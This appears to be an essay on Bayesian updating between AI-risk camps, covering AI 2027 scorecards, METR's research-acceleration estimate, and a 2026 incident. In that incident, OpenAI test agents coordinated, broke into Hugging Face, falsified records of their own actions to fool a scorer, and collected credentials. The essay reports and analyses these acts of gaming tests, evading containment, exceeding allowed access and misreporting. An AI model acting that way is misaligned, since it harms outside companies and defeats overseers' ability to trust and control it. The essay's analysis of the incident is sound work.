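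The essay's demand can be misused, though. If only believers can say what their view predicted, and they say it only after the event, no outcome can count against it. One commenter argues that examining the thinking behind each view can turn into unproductive introspection, while looking for concrete predictions to bet on keeps people honest but draws them towards questions that are easy to settle. On takeoff, at least, somebody did write down concrete predictions.

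### How has AI 2027 fared?

*AI 2027* describes the months from 2025 to the end of 2027 in detail, with numbers. One of its authors, Scott Alexander, presented it in *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the authors thought there was about an 80% chance that reality would be slower. If progress falls somewhat behind the scenario's schedule, that would hardly refute them.

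*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The scenario's takeoff starts about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), which moves the start to the end of 2027.

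One of the misses concerned the gap between companies, which Sacks had pointed to. *AI 2027* put the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind it in late 2025. The AI Futures Project found a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies. A reader commented that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader because different companies were ahead in different areas, which is Sacks's third observation. Sacks was therefore more accurate about the structure of the race than the best-known fast scenario was. He also expected open models to play a major role. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a different forecast of AGI by 2027, names the prediction that open models would fade as that forecast's clearest miss.

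Later scorecards were more favorable. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, published on LessWrong in April 2026, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Its compiler was struck that the dangers were arriving before the general abilities expected to produce them. Anthropic had reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown software flaws, roughly a year before the scenario's AI could do the same. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also recorded failed predictions. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and security at the leading companies was worse than they had predicted. On their preferred index, the best Chinese models were about four months behind, compared with six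 in the scenario, though the forecasters suspected that the true gap was larger.

That same month, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #181* that by one measure 19 of the scenario's 24 predictions for 2026 had already come true. He added that AI was having less practical effect than he would have expected from systems this capable.

These tallies don't measure how strongly the evidence favours one camp over the other, as a Bayes factor would. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, and it admitted that one of the correct ones was already true on the day of publication. More importantly, a tally bears on the dispute between the camps only if the sceptics would have predicted something different, and at the July 2025 workshop the two sides had agreed on nearly everything about the near term.

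AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, had meanwhile revised its own timelines in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. These large revisions changed when the forecasters expected a dangerous takeoff, but nobody involved stopped expecting one.

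### AI research speeds up

In November 2026, new evidence arrived about AI improving AI, a part of runaway takeoff that Sacks had not discussed much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Performance varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that required writing the complex code that runs finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

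METR had just spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. As 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, which means AI would have added about 0.7 times the earlier pace (0.8 × 0.9).

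The result surprised even people who had been predicting something like it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system so good that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

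There are reasons for caution. In the public version, METR removed the evidence for its conclusion that growth in computing power can't explain the acceleration. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, unlike much real research. The 80% figure is an acknowledged guess. AI's contribution to research was also one of the measures on which *AI 2027* had looked furthest behind in August, so part of the swing may come from using a different measure.

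A result that surprises both sides can still favour one of them. Suppose the concerned camp had given 2% to a speed-up of this size by November 2026 and the sceptical camp 0.5%. If the speed-up is certainly real, the Bayes factor is 4 in favour of the concerned camp. But if there was a 1% chance that METR would have reported it even if it wasn't real, the concerned camp's probability for the report rises to about 3% and the sceptics' to about 1.5%, so the factor falls to 2. Even a small chance of a false report weakens the evidence this much because both camps thought the speed-up so unlikely.

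The speed-up also affects how long the race will stay close. If one company worked at 1.9 times the old pace for a year while its rivals stayed at the old pace, it would make 23 months of ordinary progress while they made 12, and a lead of one or two months would grow to about a year. If they all speed up together, they can remain level throughout a takeoff. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, but OpenAI's figures show that AI is doing a good deal of the research there too.

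### Which scenarios gained and which lost?

Runaway takeoff combines two claims, that AI will rapidly speed up its own development and that a single system will end up far ahead. The close race between AI companies counted against the second claim, and the news of late 2026 supports the first. Of the scenarios that people who fear catastrophe have in mind, the one that has gained the most plausibility is therefore a fast takeoff with several companies close together. Whether people deserve credit for such a version depends on when they first proposed it.

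| Sub-scenario | Change since mid-2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned: one system runs away | Lost, then recovered partly | Rivals stayed level, but research sped up |
| Concerned: gradual loss of control | Gained | Companies hand more of their research to AI |
| Concerned: misuse | Gained | AI became good at finding software flaws earlier than expected |
| Sceptical: stall | Lost heavily | Capabilities kept rising, at one company about twice as fast |
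| Sceptical: slow absorption | Gained from the stall, now under strain | Practical effects lag behind abilities, but AI may be automating its own development |
| Sceptical: easy alignment | Little change | Faster research says little about whether AI will do what people want |

Very capable systems have had limited practical effects, as supporters of slow absorption predicted, so that view should have gained most of the weight that the stall lost. But Narayanan had said his framework applies only if there is no discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, and METR's estimate is the first serious sign of one.

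Paul Christiano, who had bet against Yudkowsky because he expected gradual progress, has moved furthest. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants companies to pause. Mowshowitz's survey of reactions to METR's report also found many sceptics.

Opinion shifts less between the camps. A person might have given the two camps even odds in early 2025, with 16% of the concerned camp's weight on a sub-scenario in which a runaway leader should already have been visible. The close race raises their credence in the sceptics to 53%. If METR's report then favours the concerned camp by a factor of 2, their credence in that camp rises to about 64%.

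## Did the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 prove them right?

Sacks claimed victory for the sceptics in August 2025. The other side had a much more dramatic event to point to in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves, and complained that few people seemed ready to face what it implied.

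The break-in favours the concerned camp, but on reasonable assumptions the Bayes factor is only about 2. It changed the weights of the views within each camp more than the odds between the camps.

### What the agents were after

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must use a particular software flaw to reach a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to see how capable they were. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days they spent at OpenAI for METR. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

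According to the first reports, the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they expected.

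Words like "wanted" and "expected" need some care when applied to the agents. The neuroscientist Anil Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things", but he said that a popular account of the episode, which described the rise and fall of AI civilizations, was dangerously misleading. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed with him. To judge the camps, we only need to know that the agents wrote down plans to raise their scores and then acted on them, not whether they felt anything.

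The break-in is unlikely to have been the marketing stunt some readers suspected, since Hugging Face had reported it to the police before anyone there knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. We can be nearly certain that the break-in happened, which is not true of the faster research at Anthropic that METR estimated. People disagree about what the break-in means.

### Cheating on a test or hiding a plan?

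People in the concerned camp have two different accounts of how a misaligned AI would behave during testing. In the task-driven account, training teaches a system to succeed by any means, so we should see clumsy misbehaviour early. In the scheming account, a system has aims that reach far beyond the task, and it behaves well under observation until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in was a "textbook-perfect example" of the first. He compared it to the paperclip maximizer, an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into them. That AI also did what it was told. *AI 2027* had argued that companies would train language models to complete long tasks, and that this training would give the models goals based on success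 at those tasks.

OpenAI's findings fit this account well. During one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, elaborate cheating became more common, and training then reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. But the agents were trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A system pursuing a long-term plan would probably not have spent days attacking a well-known company for the sake of an exam.

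So the break-in should move weight from hidden scheming to task-driven misbehaviour. It can't rule scheming out, because a system that was good at scheming wouldn't have drawn attention to itself. A careless response to the break-in could also make scheming more likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander quotes Beth Barnes of METR, who praised OpenAI for not training models against what they write in their reasoning, since such training might only teach them to conceal their bad intentions.

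Is task-driven misbehaviour dangerous enough to worry about this century? Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, found a little comfort in the break-in being task-driven. Soon after the news broke, he wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the system was following instructions, had set itself no high-level goals, and was trying to cheat on a test rather than take over the world. He still called the incident a wake-up call and wanted AI companies to slow down or pause, so he shows how someone can reject a frightening sub-scenario without being relaxed about AI.

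OpenAI's August findings somewhat weaken Marcus's first point. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, saw this as a possible case of instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means, such as money, information or freedom from interference, tend to be useful for very different goals. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that the behavior illustrated the idea but was not its pure form, because the model hadn't sought general power.

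This kind of motivation becomes dangerous when combined with much greater ability. The most reliable way to get a high score may eventually be to take control from the people who do the scoring, and the agents' behaviour in July gives little reason to think a stronger system of the same kind would hold back. But systems that don't mind being caught afterwards give people warnings and a chance to respond, which makes this route to catastrophe less dangerous than hidden scheming, though not safe.

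### Imitation or bad security?

The break-in counted most against sceptics who had argued that language models have no goals and only predict the next word. In practice, they said, this means imitating people, so a model told to play a helpful assistant will be helpful. Hugging Face's Thomas Wolf became suspicious because the intruder didn't behave like a human hacker. It kept looking at cybersecurity datasets, while a human attacker would have wanted something to sell. This weakens a possible defence of the sceptics' view, that a model taking a hacking test might imitate one of the many hackers on the internet.

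Other sceptics can treat the break-in as an ordinary security failure, the kind companies and regulators learn to prevent. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it more of a systems problem than an alignment problem. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), thought a freely downloadable model from 2025 could do something similar in most networks, given the right tools. He said the break-in was surprising only to people who had assumed OpenAI's test environments were sounder.

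Ptacek probably overstates what the older models could do. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) judged that downloadable models weren't yet capable enough. It agreed that nobody should have been surprised by what the best models could do, since in earlier tests they had taken over simulated company networks, which would take human experts several days. But it treated the model's choice to attack as a separate and very important matter, and the camps disagree far more about that choice than about the ability.

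There is good evidence of poor security. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the managers dealing with a related security incident in July didn't know what it meant. It is less clear that better security would solve the problem. OpenAI had wiped the message board by rebuilding the service the agents were using, but the agents had another one running by 8 July. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz said it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI can do.

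Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argued that stronger containment addresses the wrong problem, because the training produces models that keep trying to get out. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, much more monitoring and stricter requirements on alignment. The sceptics who expected institutions to cope will have a good case if such break-ins stop, but will have lost their best explanation if the break-ins continue despite these measures.

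The break-in may have weakened a third sceptical view, that alignment will turn out to be easy, much less than it seems. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the break-in didn't convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he didn't know what would. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, also thinks misalignment is a serious danger, but he warned others who share that worry not to claim that the break-in shows current alignment methods don't work. He suspected that some of the models had never had any alignment training, in which case people who made that claim would look foolish when the facts came out.

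How much the break-in counts as evidence depends on whether the model had alignment training, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that if such training works, the probability of a model doing something like this is 5% with the training and 40% without it. If the training doesn't work, the probability is 50% for both. The break-in then favours "it doesn't work" by a factor of 10 if the model had the training, but only 1.25 if it didn't. For someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the main model had no such training, the weighted averages are 33% and 50%, which give a factor of 1.5. This weakens Carroll's claim less than the stronger one, because he said only that misalignment would be a key concern.

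### How much should the odds change?

To estimate a Bayes factor for the camps, we have to specify the date of the forecasts and the event being forecast. Here the date is early 2025, and the event is AI agents breaking into another company's systems by the end of 2026 without anyone telling them to. The weights and likelihoods below are guesses. "Other" includes runaway takeoff and misuse on the concerned side, and a stall, slow adoption and easy alignment on the sceptical side.

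| Sub-scenario | Old weight | Likelihood | Weight × likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned: task-driven misbehaviour | 40% | 0.5 | 0.200 | 63% |
| Concerned: hidden scheming | 30% | 0.15 | 0.045 | 14% |
| Concerned: other | 30% | 0.25 | 0.075 | 23% |
| **Concerned camp overall** | | | **0.320** | |
| Sceptical: models only imitate | 30% | 0.03 | 0.009 | 5% |
| Sceptical: fixable security failures | 40% | 0.3 | 0.120 | 69% |
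| Sceptical: other | 30% | 0.15 | 0.045 | 26% |
| **Sceptical camp overall** | | | **0.174** | |

The Bayes factor is 0.32 ÷ 0.174, or about 1.8 in favour of the concerned camp, which is a little under one bit. It takes someone from even odds to 65% confidence in that camp's view. Inside the sceptical camp, the odds of "models only imitate" against "fixable security failures" fell by a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. Inside the concerned camp, the odds of task-driven misbehaviour against hidden scheming rose by a factor of 3.3, or 1.7 bits.

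The result depends most on the likelihood for fixable security failures. At 0.5, the same as for task-driven misbehaviour, the factor falls to 1.3, and at 0.1 it rises to 3.4. The weights also matter. The factor would be 3.6 if 60% of the sceptical camp had believed that models only imitate and 20% had held each of the other two sub-scenarios, while 60% of the concerned camp had expected task-driven misbehaviour and 10% had expected scheming. A fair range is therefore from just above 1 to about 4. A factor of ten would require nearly all sceptics to have thought that models could only imitate, and the ones who talk about institutions plainly didn't.

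The effect on the overall risk estimate is smaller still. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 25% under task-driven misbehaviour, 50% under hidden scheming, 30% under the other concerned sub-scenarios and 1% under every sceptical one. The concerned camp's own estimate falls from 34% to 30%, because weight has moved to a less dangerous sub-scenario. The overall estimate of the person who started with even odds rises from 17.5% to 19.6%. If the weights inside the camps had stayed the same, it would have risen to 22.4%.

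### Was it reassuring that nobody got hurt?

Tyler Cowen thought people were ignoring the good news. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), he gave one possible reason to worry more, which was that the break-in came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected. He also gave two possible reasons to worry less: an "inferior" Chinese AI model had apparently defended Hugging Face well, and nobody had been harmed as far as anyone could tell. He called the net effect indeterminate.

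The second item was a mistake. As Astral Codex Ten explains, OpenAI's agents got in and did what they wanted, and Hugging Face used the Chinese model afterwards to work out what had happened, not to stop them. Alexander was harsher about the third item. If the first cloud of an approaching hurricane brings a town only light rain, nobody concludes that hurricanes are mild. Once we know that AI agents will break into companies, he argued, we can judge the danger from what we already know about hacking and about how quickly AI improves.

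As Cowen says, the lack of damage favours the sceptics, but Alexander is right that the effect is small. The probability of a harmless break-in is the probability of a break-in times the probability that a break-in would be harmless. Suppose the concerned camp would have given an 85% chance that the first one did no serious damage, and the sceptics 95%. Then the lack of damage favours the sceptics by 1.12 to 1, which lowers the factor in the concerned camp's favour from 1.8 to 1.6. It would cancel the effect of the break-in itself only if the concerned camp had given about a 48% chance that the first one would do serious damage. Most people in that camp had said that early incidents would be small, which is why they called them warning shots.

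### Why can the same news move people in opposite directions?

In *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes considers how people react when a public figure announces that a drug is unsafe. A listener who trusts him will become much more worried about the drug, while one who thinks he would have said so whether or not it was true will hardly react. Both are reasoning correctly, and they may end up further apart than they began. Reactions to the break-in follow the same pattern. Someone who thinks OpenAI's test environments were leaky, as Ptacek does, learns mostly about OpenAI, while someone who thought they were secure learns a good deal about the models.

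Two people can even move in opposite directions on the same evidence without either making a mistake. In a 2014 paper, *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp worked out when this can happen. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each of the rival hypotheses, they have to move the same way. But if the evidence also depends on something else, and they hold different beliefs about that, they can move in opposite directions.

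With camps, the "something else" is the weight each person gives to the scenarios within a camp. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with even odds and accept every likelihood in the table. Ana also accepts the weights, so she goes from 50% to 65% for the concerned camp. Ben thinks that if AI is dangerous, it is because of hidden scheming, so he gives scheming 80% of the concerned camp's weight, and task-driven misbehaviour and the rest 10% each. He gives 90% of the sceptical camp's weight to fixable security failures and 10% to the "other" scenarios. With these weights, the break-in has an overall probability of 19.5% under the concerned camp's view and 28.5% under the sceptics' view, so Ben goes from 50% to 41% for the concerned camp. The break-in was noisy and the agents barely tried to hide it from people, which is roughly what he would expect from bad security but not from a schemer.

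Jern and colleagues showed that polarization can be rational, not that it usually is. Ben's reasoning holds up only if he gave scheming that much weight before July. If he decided afterwards that scheming was the only version of the worry he had ever taken seriously, he is choosing his weights to suit the result. Checking a claim of vindication includes looking for this, among other things.

### Who should have been surprised?

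Alexander wrote that he found it hard to understand people who changed their minds because of the break-in, since anyone who had followed the subject should have expected it. In the 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the principle that if you already know you will be more worried once the danger is in front of you, you should be more worried now.

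Bayes' rule limits how far an expected event can move anyone. The new probability of a claim is at most its old probability divided by the probability you gave to the event. Someone who was 95% sure that something like the break-in would happen, and who put the risk of catastrophe at 34%, can therefore go no higher than 36%. Someone who started from the same 34% but gave the event a 20% chance could go as high as 100%.

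By July, anyone following the evidence should have thought a break-in likely. Mowshowitz reports that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, one leading model had tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and another 12.6%. The factor of 1.8 applies to forecasts made in early 2025. If, just before the break-in, the concerned camp put the chance of one at 90% and the sceptics put it at 75%, the factor was only 1.2. The rest of the evidence had already come from less dramatic events, much as it had with the Olympiad medal.

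People who say they saw it coming should also have been ready to lower their estimates if nothing had happened. Suppose the person who was 95% sure moved from 34% to 35% after the break-in. Their possible later estimates, weighted by probability, had to average 34%, so they would have had to drop to 15% if the deadline had passed without an incident. Someone who wouldn't have lowered their estimate in that case can't claim much credit for barely raising it in July.

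Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander was puzzled, because Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have found it entirely predictable. According to the *Financial Times*, which Mowshowitz quotes, staff involved in testing and security were unsurprised but completely "freaked out". As Carlsmith's essay explains, people can accept a forecast intellectually without feeling that it is about the real world, and their feelings catch up with their beliefs when the event happens. This change in feeling may be useful, but it isn't new evidence about AI.

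Some of the details were new evidence, though. Before METR and OpenAI published their findings in August, Alexander had written that nothing about the break-in was conceptually surprising. A person could have been quite sure that an agent would cheat its way out of a test without expecting hundreds of agents with different tasks to organize themselves, let alone some of them to risk failing their own task to gather information for the others. This should mostly lead people in the concerned camp to give more weight to accounts in which many AI systems act together, which they had tended to discuss less than a single superintelligence.

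The risk also depends on how people respond. While people were still arguing about the break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo were among those who had most clearly predicted misbehaviour like the break-in, and the letter made both slightly more hopeful. Alexander reckoned that it raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chances of survival by a few percentage points, and he agreed with Kokotajlo.

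## When does reweighting scenarios become moving the goalposts?

The close race between AI companies led people in the concerned camp to shift weight from runaway takeoff to gradual loss of control, and the Hugging Face break-in led them to shift it from hidden scheming to task-driven misbehaviour. Both times, they could keep their conclusion. A critic can fairly ask what evidence would make them give it up.

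The complaint that reweighting moves the goalposts is serious, because with enough sub-scenarios one will fit almost any news, and if none does, somebody can quickly write a new one. Most people don't write down their weights, so nobody can check whether they were different last year. Whoever backed the right scenario takes the credit, and everyone else says they never gave much weight to the one that failed. If this can go on indefinitely, the camp's members aren't learning from evidence. Sceptics can do the same by moving from "progress will stall" to "adoption will be slow".

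Reweighting becomes moving the goalposts when people add or enlarge a scenario after seeing the result, because their failed predictions then don't count against them. It isn't if they had stated the scenarios and set the weights beforehand, and are now shifting weight away from the ones that failed.

### How scientists protect a theory

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science writing around 1970, thought scientists normally protect the core of a theory. When a prediction fails, they blame an auxiliary assumption, one of the extra assumptions needed to get from the theory to the prediction. He didn't think this was always a mistake. He called a research programme progressive if the repairs lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known results. But Mayo (1996) notes in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* that he conceded scientists could defend any core "progressively".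 His distinction also gives no measure of how much a failed prediction should count against the theory.

The philosopher Jon Dorling worked out the probabilities for one famous case in 1979 and returned to it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982). Nineteenth-century astronomers saw the moon gradually speeding up by an amount that Newton's theory didn't predict. Their calculation assumed that neither tidal friction nor anything else was noticeably changing the Earth's rotation, which matters because the moon appears to speed up if the Earth slows down. Dorling guessed that a typical astronomer was 90% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure of the assumption about the Earth.

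Newton's theory is like a camp with two sub-scenarios here, one in which the Earth's rotation is steady and one in which it isn't. Dorling's likelihoods for the observed speeding-up were:

| | Steady rotation (60%) | Changing rotation (40%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory is right | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0200 |
| Some rival theory is right | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0206 |

The failed prediction gives a Bayes factor of only 1.03 against Newton's theory, so the astronomer's belief in it falls from 90% to 89.7%. His belief in the auxiliary assumption of a steady rotation falls from 60% to 0.3%.

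This is because most rival theories couldn't explain the moon's behaviour either. Dorling gave only 2% of the belief in rivals to theories that could explain it with a steady Earth. If all the rivals could have explained it that way, the Bayes factor against Newton would have been 2.5, and belief in his theory would have dropped to 78%. Dorling found that the share of belief given to such rivals matters more than the initial probabilities of the theory and the assumption.

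The same measurement had earlier looked like a success for Newton's theory, because a mistake by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace led astronomers to think the theory predicted the moon's speeding-up. On Dorling's numbers, that success would have favoured Newton by about 30 to 1 and raised belief in his theory to 99.6%. Astronomers did treat it as a triumph, and they treated the later failure as a minor embarrassment. Both reactions were reasonable, because at first only Newton's theory seemed to explain the speeding-up, and later no theory did.

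Dorling disapproved of using this to protect a favourite theory. According to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), he wrote that he meant to attack the cavalier attitude of Lakatos and others to refutations. He thought this attitude was justified only if the theory was already much more likely than not and no plausible rival could readily explain the awkward result. His counterexample was Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as nearly every rival theory would have predicted, so the failure should have badly damaged Marx's theory.

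Disputes about AI risk rarely meet Dorling's conditions. Many people start with far less than 90% confidence in either camp, and the other side can usually explain the new evidence too. For instance, someone who expected a stall would have predicted roughly the close race we see between companies.

### A core that deserved to lose

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach did a similar calculation in 1989 for a theory that turned out to be false. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine should have weighed 36, but chemists measured 35.83. Prout blamed the measurements. Howson and Urbach supposed that chemists were 90% sure of his hypothesis and 60% sure that the measurements were accurate enough to test it. *The Duhem Problem* reports that the chlorine figure lowers belief in the hypothesis only to 87.8%, but lowers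 belief in the measurements to 7.3%.

So Prout's reaction was reasonable given his beliefs, even though he was wrong. A core that survives the calculation may still be false. The result also depends on the 90%, which may describe chemists in England but not those on the Continent, who were sceptical from the start.

Still, Prout's supporters had to lower their odds on the hypothesis from 9 to 1 to 7.2 to 1, a Bayes factor of 1.25 against it. If ten elements had given results as awkward as this one, each with its own independent chance of a bad measurement, the factors would have multiplied to 9.3 and belief in the hypothesis would have dropped to 49%. A camp can keep its view after any one such result, but its members have to keep track of the combined effect.

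Mayo rejects this approach. If the theory and the auxiliary assumption are swapped throughout Dorling's calculation, in the likelihoods as well as the starting beliefs, it implies that Newton's theory is at fault instead. She concludes that scientists can't use the calculation to decide which belief is at fault. She would have them test the assumption itself, in this case by finding out whether the tides slow the Earth.

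She is right that the calculations can't supply their own inputs. But her advice fits well with a Bayesian account, because an independent test of the assumption provides more evidence to update on. Someone who says the Hugging Face break-in only showed bad security is in effect proposing an auxiliary assumption, which OpenAI's promised security improvements will help test.

### What honest reweighting costs

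An honest camp is scored on the overall probability it gave to a result beforehand. Suppose, as an invented example, that in 2023 two camps estimated the probability that AI would be able to do a day of skilled programming without help by the end of 2026. The sceptical camp put 70% of its weight on a stall, 20% on easy alignment and 10% on a catch-all. It gave the result a probability of 5% under a stall, 60% under easy alignment and 40% under the catch-all, which makes its overall probability 19.5%. The concerned camp's overall probability was 60%.

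AI can now do this. The sceptical camp's overall probability that it would was 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 19.5%, so the Bayes factor is 3.1 in favour of the concerned camp. Within the sceptical camp, the probability of a stall drops from 70% to 18%. Its members can and should say that they no longer expect a stall, but their earlier expectation still counts against the camp, and an onlooker who began with even odds between the two camps now gives the concerned camp's view a 75% probability.

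Now suppose a sceptic thinks of slow adoption only after seeing the result. If adoption were slow, there would still have been an 80% chance of AI programming this well by 2026. The sceptic says slow adoption was always the main reason for doubt, and moves 50 points of weight from the stall scenario to slow adoption.

| How the sceptic keeps the account | Overall probability | Bayes factor for the concerned camp | Onlooker's belief in the concerned camp |
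|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as stated in 2023 | 19.5% | 3.1 | 75% |
| Slow adoption added afterwards with 50% | 57% | 1.05 | 51% |
| Slow adoption drawn from the catch-all | 19.5% | 3.1 | 75% |

In the second row, almost the whole loss disappears, though the evidence hasn't changed. The sceptic can get this effect just as well by quietly raising the weight of an old scenario as by inventing a new one.

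In the third row, the sceptic admits that slow adoption was one of the possibilities nobody had described in 2023. Its weight then can't exceed the catch-all's 10%, and the camp's score stays the same because the catch-all was already counted with a probability of 40%. If the camp had stated a weight for the catch-all but no probability, its score would be partly open to argument. The most generous treatment would give slow adoption the full 10% weight and make the result certain under it. The camp's overall probability would then be 25.5%, and the Bayes factor would still be 2.4.

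People can still consider ideas they have late, since many good scientific theories came after the evidence they explained. But a late idea has to start with little weight and gain more by predicting later events better than its rivals do. Its small starting weight limits how much it can harm the camp in the long run.

The catch-all can also be too large or too small. The philosopher Abner Shimony advised scientists to keep a fairly high probability for hypotheses they haven't thought of, and Mayo complains that Dorling left only 10% for all the alternatives to Newton combined, known or unknown. The AI researchers who gave 20% to "other scenarios" in the 2020 survey did something like what Shimony advised. But a camp that puts all its probability in the catch-all can't predict much. Suppose it gives 50% to each answer on ten independent yes-or-no questions, and a rival gives 80% to the answer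 that turns out to be right each time. The likelihood ratio is then about 110 to 1 in the rival's favor.

*The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman, Tenenbaum and Woodward, 2010) offers a more principled way to give new hypotheses a starting probability. It arranges hypotheses in levels, with a general theory above more specific ones. Data bear directly on the specific hypotheses, and through them on the general theory. The general theory also determines which specific hypotheses are plausible, including ones that nobody has written down yet. A scientist who thinks of a new one can then work out its starting probability from the general theory, without choosing a number to suit the data.

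"AI will be very dangerous" and "AI won't be very dangerous" are much looser than the theories in that kind of model. Neither implies a probability for scenarios that nobody has described. Until someone defines the camps more precisely, a catch-all scenario with a stated probability is a crude but workable substitute.

### What experts do when their forecasts fail

People often don't lower their confidence in a view as much as they should after a failed prediction, even when they have stated their probabilities in advance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For some forecasts, he asked them how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, how likely various outcomes were if that view was right, and how likely they were if a rival view was right.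 He could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert's confidence should change once the outcome was known.

Experts whose forecasts had failed changed their confidence much less than their own numbers implied they should, while those who had been right adjusted more easily. Many experts also remembered their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Someone can therefore make the move in the second row of the table without being dishonest, because they can sincerely believe that slow adoption was always their main reason for doubt.

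The experts made many excuses for their missed forecasts. Some said that the conditions for the forecast had never been met, that an outside shock had interfered, that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it would still happen. Others said that politics was too unpredictable for the miss to matter, or that they had made the right kind of mistake, because overestimating a threat was safer than underestimating it.

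Any of these can be true, but Tetlock was suspicious because people used them so selectively. He subtitled a 1998 paper on the subject "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right" because experts who had been right showed little interest in how close they had come to being wrong.

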